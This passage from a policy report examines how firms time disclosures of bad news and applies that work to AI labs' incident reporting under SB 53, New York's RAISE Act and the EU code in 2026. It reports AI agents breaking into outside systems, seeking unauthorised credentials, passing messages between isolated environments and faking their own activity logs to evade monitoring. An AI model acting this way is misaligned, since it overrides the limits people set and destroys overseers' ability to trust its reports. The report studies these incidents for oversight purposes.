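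A smaller fall in share price does not prove that followers gained by waiting. strategy+business' *Understanding the Ricochet Effect of Bad News* says that one company's bad news can also lower its competitors' share prices, because investors expect them to have similar problems. If a rival's recall takes 2% off a carmaker's shares and the carmaker's own recall then takes off another 3%, the second fall is smaller, but the carmaker has still lost the 5% it might have lost by going first.

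In the week after the announcement, followers with the same type of fault as the first mover did better than first movers by 0.15 percentage points, and those with a different type did better by 0.11 points, after the researchers allowed for other differences between the recalls. If the ripple effect explained the whole difference, followers with the same type of fault should have had much smaller falls than the rest, because investors would have expected their recalls. The similarity between the two results suggests that followers benefited mostly from reporting alongside others, though investors could also have marked down every carmaker after the first recall.

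A company can hide bad news without waiting for a competitor to announce its own. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) studied US companies' announcements of data breaches and measured "news pressure", or how much other news was competing for attention on the day. According to a news release from INFORMS (2022), which published the study, companies deliberately timed these announcements to coincide with other big stories.

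In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, the median company lost $347 million in market value when it announced a breach on a day with average news pressure, and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier. The true benefit of announcing on a busy day is larger than this comparison suggests if companies save their worst breaches for such days, and smaller if they save mild ones. A pattern of dates also can't show what any one company intended.

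Studies of when AI labs publish disclosures should therefore consider other news as well as rivals' reports. For example, OpenAI's report on Astra's poor safety work came out the day after the US midterm elections. A test for peer timing would not flag that date. It may well be a coincidence, but election news was likely to draw attention away from the report.

### When the firm knew

Recall dates alone cannot show whether a carmaker was holding back a known defect or found it only after a rival's recall. Kaitlin Wowak, who worked on the recall study, said in the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, doesn't require makers to report when they became aware of a defect. Most of those dates are in NHTSA's files anyway, because the law requires makers to describe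 the main events that led to each recall. But the descriptions are in ordinary prose, which is hard to search.

For *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) searched 82,785 documents for the date each vehicle maker said it first learned of a defect. They found it for 2,120 of the 2,217 recalls between 2009 and 2018. The average delay between that date and the recall ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Delays also varied widely within companies. General Motors took 5 days to issue one recall and 2,581 to issue another.

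Makers took longer when the defect affected more vehicles. This is consistent with firms delaying their worst news the longest, but large recalls also involved more steps, so some of the extra time may have gone into investigating. Makers also took longer over recalls that NHTSA had pushed them into, which suggests that some had been delaying.

These dates come from the makers, who have a reason to claim that they learned of a defect late. Astvansh and colleagues compared the dates with 1.6 million complaints drivers had sent to NHTSA. They found a complaint about the same defect that predated the maker's date in only 21 of the 2,120 cases. That is reassuring, but a maker can learn of a defect from its own tests or a supplier long before any driver complains.

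Discovery dates would let researchers test for sheltering much more directly. They could take all the makers that already knew of a defect when a rival announced a recall, and check whether those makers then hurried their own recalls. If only makers that learned of their defects after the rival's recall followed it, prompted search would be the more likely explanation.

A record of when a firm had planned to report would also help. Chinese listed companies schedule their annual reports in advance, and *Waiting and following* (Cao and Wang, 2021) used those schedules to show that companies both waited for others in their industry and followed them. AI labs presumably keep similar schedules for their system cards and incident reports. If a lab moved its planned date forward the day after a rival's announcement, that would be much better evidence of a reaction than two publication dates a week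 apart.

### News that can help as well as hurt

Recalls, data breaches and earnings warnings are bad news for a company, so they are better comparisons for an AI lab's safety incidents than for its capability findings, which can help or hurt the lab. Capability findings are probably closest to clinical trial results, which can raise or lower a drug firm's value and may also give competitors useful information.

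Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?*, found that drug firms were less likely to disclose their trial results when more of their peers had done so. An earlier version of the paper covered 5,035 trials by US firms between 2007 and 2014, and compared firms studying the same medical condition. When firms did disclose results, they were also less likely to do so on time if their peers had disclosed theirs. The researchers thought fear of helping competitors was an important reason.

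They also considered whether the peers' results had changed the research itself. Firms were more likely to abandon a trial after several peers had published closely related results, and an abandoned trial may leave nothing worth disclosing. The researchers' tests suggested that abandoned trials did not explain why firms disclosed less.

A common shock is a less likely explanation here than for recalls. If interest in a disease suddenly rose, we would expect all the firms working on it to publish more, but Capkun and colleagues found the opposite. Strong competition is a more plausible alternative. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that firms in more competitive markets disclosed fewer of their results. A crowded market could therefore have many peer disclosures and many secretive firms even if no firm was reacting to another. To rule this out, researchers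 have to compare markets with similar levels of competition.

Chandrika Rathee, Sumeet Malik and Rossella Salandra found that some drug firms race to disclose trial results before their competitors, according to the Rotterdam School of Management. They also found that some firms edit a trial's aims after completing it, or publish favourably worded papers alongside the results. The law required the firms they studied to publish. Perhaps firms prefer to keep quiet when they can, but try to publish first when they know they will have to publish anyway. The two studies do not test that idea directly.

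Drug firms also publish more when they think investors are undervaluing them, according to HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*. An AI lab that is raising money might have a similar reason to publish an impressive capability finding. This motive resembles publicity matching, but it doesn't depend on a rival having reported anything.

In 2025 and 2026, several labs warned about biological weapons within the same few months. If capability findings worked exactly like trial results, one lab's warning would have made the others quieter. Competitors can learn which treatments are worth pursuing from a trial result, but they learn little about how to build a better model from a score on a hacking test. Secrecy is therefore probably less useful to AI labs, which also want to publicise the products that their system cards accompany.

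### Applying the tests to AI labs

The studies of earnings warnings and recalls show that companies protect themselves by releasing bad news close to when their rivals do, but they don't show that AI labs do this. There are only a handful of leading labs, and they have been reporting dangerous incidents for only a short time.

By a rough calculation, if four labs each issued twelve alarming reports a year at random times, a lab that ignored its rivals would still publish about seven of its twelve reports within nine days after a rival's report. If a recent report by a rival raised the lab's chance of publishing by half, it would publish about eight in that window.

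A researcher would need about 210 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The four labs together would take more than four years to produce them. If the effect were only 8%, the largest that Mukherjee and colleagues found for any single day in their simpler test, the researcher would need about 5,500 reports, which would take the labs more than a century. Launch seasons and follow-up reports would make the effect even harder to detect.

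Share prices are not much help yet in measuring how the timing of a report affects a lab. Anthropic listed only in November 2026, and OpenAI has not listed. Google and Meta have long price records, but their shares also respond to news about advertising and their other products. Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025) looked at sales as well as share prices in *Recall Campaign Timing*, and sales might be a better measure for a private company. But quarterly revenue cannot show the effect of publishing nine days after a rival instead of nine days before.

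Discovery dates are a more promising starting point, because a researcher can check them one incident at a time. OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face attack is the closest any lab has come to publishing a carmaker's chronology, and it dates several warnings that staff received before the break-in. Researchers could use outsiders' records to check such dates, as they used drivers' complaints for recalls. For example, if OpenAI ever says when it learned about the German wiki, anyone with the site's visitor records can check whether OpenAI staff had visited before then.

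## Reporting rules and what the public learns

Researchers could find out when carmakers learned of defects because US law requires each company to describe the events that led to a recall. No rule gives the public a similar record for AI labs. California, New York and the European Union have written rules for reporting AI incidents, but the reports go confidentially to officials. Most of what outsiders learned about the labs' accidents in 2026 came from voluntary posts, journalists and independent researchers.

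### The rules in December 2026

The table compares California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees | Models used only inside a lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Covered; large labs also send officials regular summaries of the risks |
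| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe an incident has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | Covered, as in California |
| EU code | A "serious incident" involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing from the incident reports | Covered mainly once the lab offers the model in the EU |
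| Executive Order 14409 | None; a lab may offer a model for testing | None; the government gets up to 30 days' access before trusted partners do | Nothing required | Only if the lab plans to release the model |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

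- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or copies them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

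A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Therefore, only the deception category can cover an event that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage.

The bill's maximum fine is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Amendments cut the fine from $10 million and limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

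A lab's report must include the date of the incident but not the date the lab discovered it, although the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. Officials would have to ask for the discovery date to know whether a report was on time. CalMatters (2025) explained that the public can't get the reports through records requests, and that legislators may see them only with trade secrets removed. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If only one or two labs have reported by then, officials will have to keep the summary vague to avoid identifying them.

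When a large developer releases a new frontier model, the law requires it to publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that covers these points is enough. This requirement gives labs another reason to publish capability findings by launch day. For models that stay inside the lab, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

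Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives a lab 72 hours to report from when it determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. California's deadline runs from when the lab "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue that a warning sign was not yet a discovery. Cooley notes that the White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws, so neither law is certain to last.

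The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers them a way to comply. Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities. The code also calls for companies to describe how they use each model, including to develop or test other models. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that the code doesn't specify what labs should disclose about internal use.

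Executive Order 14409 concerns tests before release, not reports of accidents. It directs agencies to develop a classified measure of hacking ability for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may then let the government examine those models early. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump pulled a previous draft in May, partly because its review window was longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as more voluntary oversight without formal licensing.

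Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous capability weeks before the public. Labs may also find the invitation hard to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### California's deadline and the July break-ins

A shared legal deadline is one possible reason labs might report at the same time. Anthropic found its incidents by 24 July, so California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 8 August. It published on 30 July, nine days before that. OpenAI connected its models with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and published the next day, two weeks before its 15-day deadline would have fallen.

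But the law did not cover these incidents. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's case had not met the SB 53 threshold and that the summer's disclosures were voluntary, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Even for a covered incident, the law would have required a confidential report, not a public post. California's deadline therefore can't explain why the labs published when they did.

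Snow's comment about OpenAI may have been premature. More than two weeks later, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which could count as deceiving a developer to evade its monitoring. SB 53 exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The state would still have to find that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define how to measure that. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

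The EU's code fits Anthropic's date better. Its five-day deadline, counted from 24 July, would have fallen on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published. However, no public evidence shows that Anthropic reported the incidents to the EU, and it isn't clear that the code covers break-ins during a lab's own tests. A report to the AI Office would not have required Anthropic to publish anything either, though a company has less to lose by going public once it has told a regulator.

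The California hearing on 10 August could have served as another kind of deadline. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin said it was already on the calendar when the stories broke, and both labs sent a witness. A company that expected questions from legislators had a reason to publish before the hearing. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, gave a different reason, saying that OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to review its logs. The legislators' briefing paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the same sequence but relies on Anthropic's own post, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

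Even if a law had covered the break-ins, people could have disagreed about when its 15-day reporting period began. If OpenAI discovered the problem on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of a server, the period would have ended on 20 July, the day before it published. If OpenAI discovered the problem on 20 July, it published two weeks before the deadline.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether anyone had used the state's new reporting portal. Snow replied that the office was sharing information with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not mention any report. Bauer-Kahan concluded that the labs' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

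### What labs publish by choice

Because the law covers so little, the labs' own policies determine most of what the public hears. OpenAI's framework of 16 September sets out how the company will track, investigate and report cases of misalignment. According to Scripps News, OpenAI called the framework voluntary, since the industry has no common standard for disclosure.

The six incidents that OpenAI released with the policy include models trying to get credentials they were not authorised to have, and passing messages between environments that should have been isolated from each other. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests harm on the scale that SB 53 covers, so the public would probably not have heard about these incidents if OpenAI had reported only what the law required. OpenAI still decides which incidents qualify, and it can change or drop the policy. But if it publishes regularly,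 critics will find it harder to explain each report as a response to a rival.

Anthropic published its report on automation the same week. Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost none in February. Anthropic defines this as taking a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a human mostly reviews the work. Claude plays some part in 90% of the research and development. About 30,000 AI agents work inside the company at any time, and safety monitoring uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task.

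Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, officials receive only confidential summaries about internal use, so no law would have given the public these figures. But Anthropic chose its own definition of "leads", and without a common definition nobody can tell whether other labs have automated more or less of their work than Anthropic has.

The two labs may have published in the same week because of political pressure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies that week to draft stronger recommendations on AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who violated it. Both labs therefore had reason to look open, whether or not either knew the other's plans. The wiki story alone would have given OpenAI a reason to do so.

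Labs differ widely in how much they share. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Seven outside experts set the grades using evidence up to 3 June, before the summer's break-ins. Google had the same grade as OpenAI but later kept its own break-ins quiet until a newspaper reported them, which suggests that the grades are a poor guide to how a lab will handle an accident.

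Only one of the ten indicators behind the grade concerns reports of serious incidents. Two others cover whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. According to the index, leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring in public than their companies' conduct justified, whereas some critics accuse the labs of selling fear.

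### Keeping rivals from learning too much

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

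That reason is plausible. If a lab has found ways to double its pace, publishing the details could accelerate the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But a company protecting its commercial lead would make the same redactions, so outsiders can't infer the motive from them. As in economic models where disclosure is costly, they also can't tell whether a firm is hiding something bad or something valuable.

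METR had at least seen the evidence before Anthropic removed it, so the public got an outsider's conclusion when it might otherwise have had only the company's. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

California's rule on redactions would not have helped much, because it covers only documents that SB 53 requires developers to publish. Developers must describe and justify any redactions in those documents, and keep the full text for five years. METR's assessment was a voluntary project by another organisation, and no law required anyone to publish it.

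Charnock and colleagues examined which details about internal models could help a competitor. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run well before the model's release. If a lab showed that it was shifting its computers towards internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. A disclosure meant to warn the public could then lead competitors to copy the dangerous activity without issuing a similar warning.

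Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries, sometimes after a short delay, and giving the details to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's automation figures are roughly this kind of summary, since a rival can't learn from "26%" how to automate its own research. But they concede that summaries can't fully protect a lab whose internal practices would look bad to regulators or auditors. Such a lab would still have a reason to keep quiet, and it could use trade secrets as the excuse.

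### An announcement on an agreed date

On 5 December two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, deliberately published their findings at the same time. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then announced the findings in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Each company also moved its own switch to newer, unaffected standards forward to the first half of 2027.

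Security researchers have long followed a similar practice with software flaws, telling the people who can fix them and holding back the details until a repair is available. Here, agreeing on a date also meant that neither company had to fear the other would publish first and take the credit. Governments had time to act. The Record reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their own switch, and that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. That confirmation makes it hard to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt.

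The public still learned very little. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement, and it took a Financial Times report to establish that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and shops use online. The companies also gave no discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how long each had known or whether one lab's finding prompted the other to look.

Agreeing on when to report makes sense for a weakness that belongs to neither company and that others need time to repair. It would be much more worrying for accidents at the labs themselves, because labs that could agree when to admit their break-ins could also agree to wait. No rival's report would then prompt anyone to search for similar incidents. Irregular came close to such an arrangement in August, when it held back its own account until most of its customers had commented.

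### Changing the rules

Legislators could start by widening the reporting rules to cover unauthorised access to other people's computers. Such a rule would have covered all the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted in 2026, without requiring a report for every fabricated citation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the OpenAI incident would have fallen under SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for a stronger SB 53. Lawmakers may also need to widen the definition of a frontier model, which is based on the computing power used in training. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and raised the question of whether to lower the threshold.

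A deadline for telling the public would take away most of a lab's freedom to choose when to report. If labs had been required to publish within 15 days of discovery, Google would have disclosed its break-ins by about mid-August, five weeks earlier than it did. The reports would still have come out close together, but it would have been obvious that this was because the labs made their discoveries close together.

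However, a deadline that runs from discovery gives a lab a reason not to search, since it can't be late in reporting something it hasn't found. Quick reports are also more likely to be wrong. In its July report, Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the model, but it withdrew that claim in September. Both state laws let labs amend their reports, and New York's 72-hour deadline will probably make amendments common.

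A public register could help even if the full reports stayed confidential. It would show when each incident happened, when the lab discovered it, and when the lab told the victims and the public. California already collects the date of the incident and could add the date of discovery to its form. Researchers could then check whether labs hold findings back until a rival reports. The labs would supply the discovery dates themselves, so someone would need the power to check those dates against internal alerts and messages. Keeping labs anonymous would be difficult because so few companies are large enough to appear in the register.

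A practical objection to any wider rule is that it could produce too many reports to read. OpenAI and Anthropic had tens of thousands of incidents under review in 2026. One official spending half an hour on each of 20,000 reports would need about five years, and a serious report could sit unread. Labs might also report everything to protect themselves. The register could require a single line for a minor incident, and a full report only when a model had entered someone else's system, caused harm or deceived its monitors.

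Someone also has to check what the labs report. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to a separate analysis by the California Assembly. Under the final law, large developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. OpenAI could therefore set the terms when it invited METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reported that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. An investigator with legal powers would not have needed to accept those limits.

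Anthropic said in September that it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Evaluators with such access can find problems. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But this access is voluntary, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

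Auditors would also need definite promises to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives labs a reason to promise little. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so a rival's release of a dangerous model could weaken their own safeguards.

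Employees may know about an incident long before outsiders do. SB 53 protects staff who handle the most serious risks if they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, although a contractor ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies' systems. SB 53 would probably not have protected an OpenAI employee who wanted the public to know about the takeover of the German wiki, because the takeover was not catastrophic and the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

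Companies may need some protection too, since California has cited OpenAI's own publications in suing it. A law could stop prosecutors from using a promptly filed report as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. A reckless lab could then confess early to weaken the case against it, but lawmakers could reduce that risk by denying the protection to labs that had ignored earlier warnings. Requiring every lab to report would also help companies, because the first to admit an accident would be less likely to be the only one.

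Publishing more could help attackers. The California Legislature said it kept the reports secret because releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Charnock and colleagues add that both human adversaries and misaligned models could use details of a lab's safeguards to evade them. These are good reasons to withhold the description of an unfixed flaw, but not the date a lab discovered it, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.
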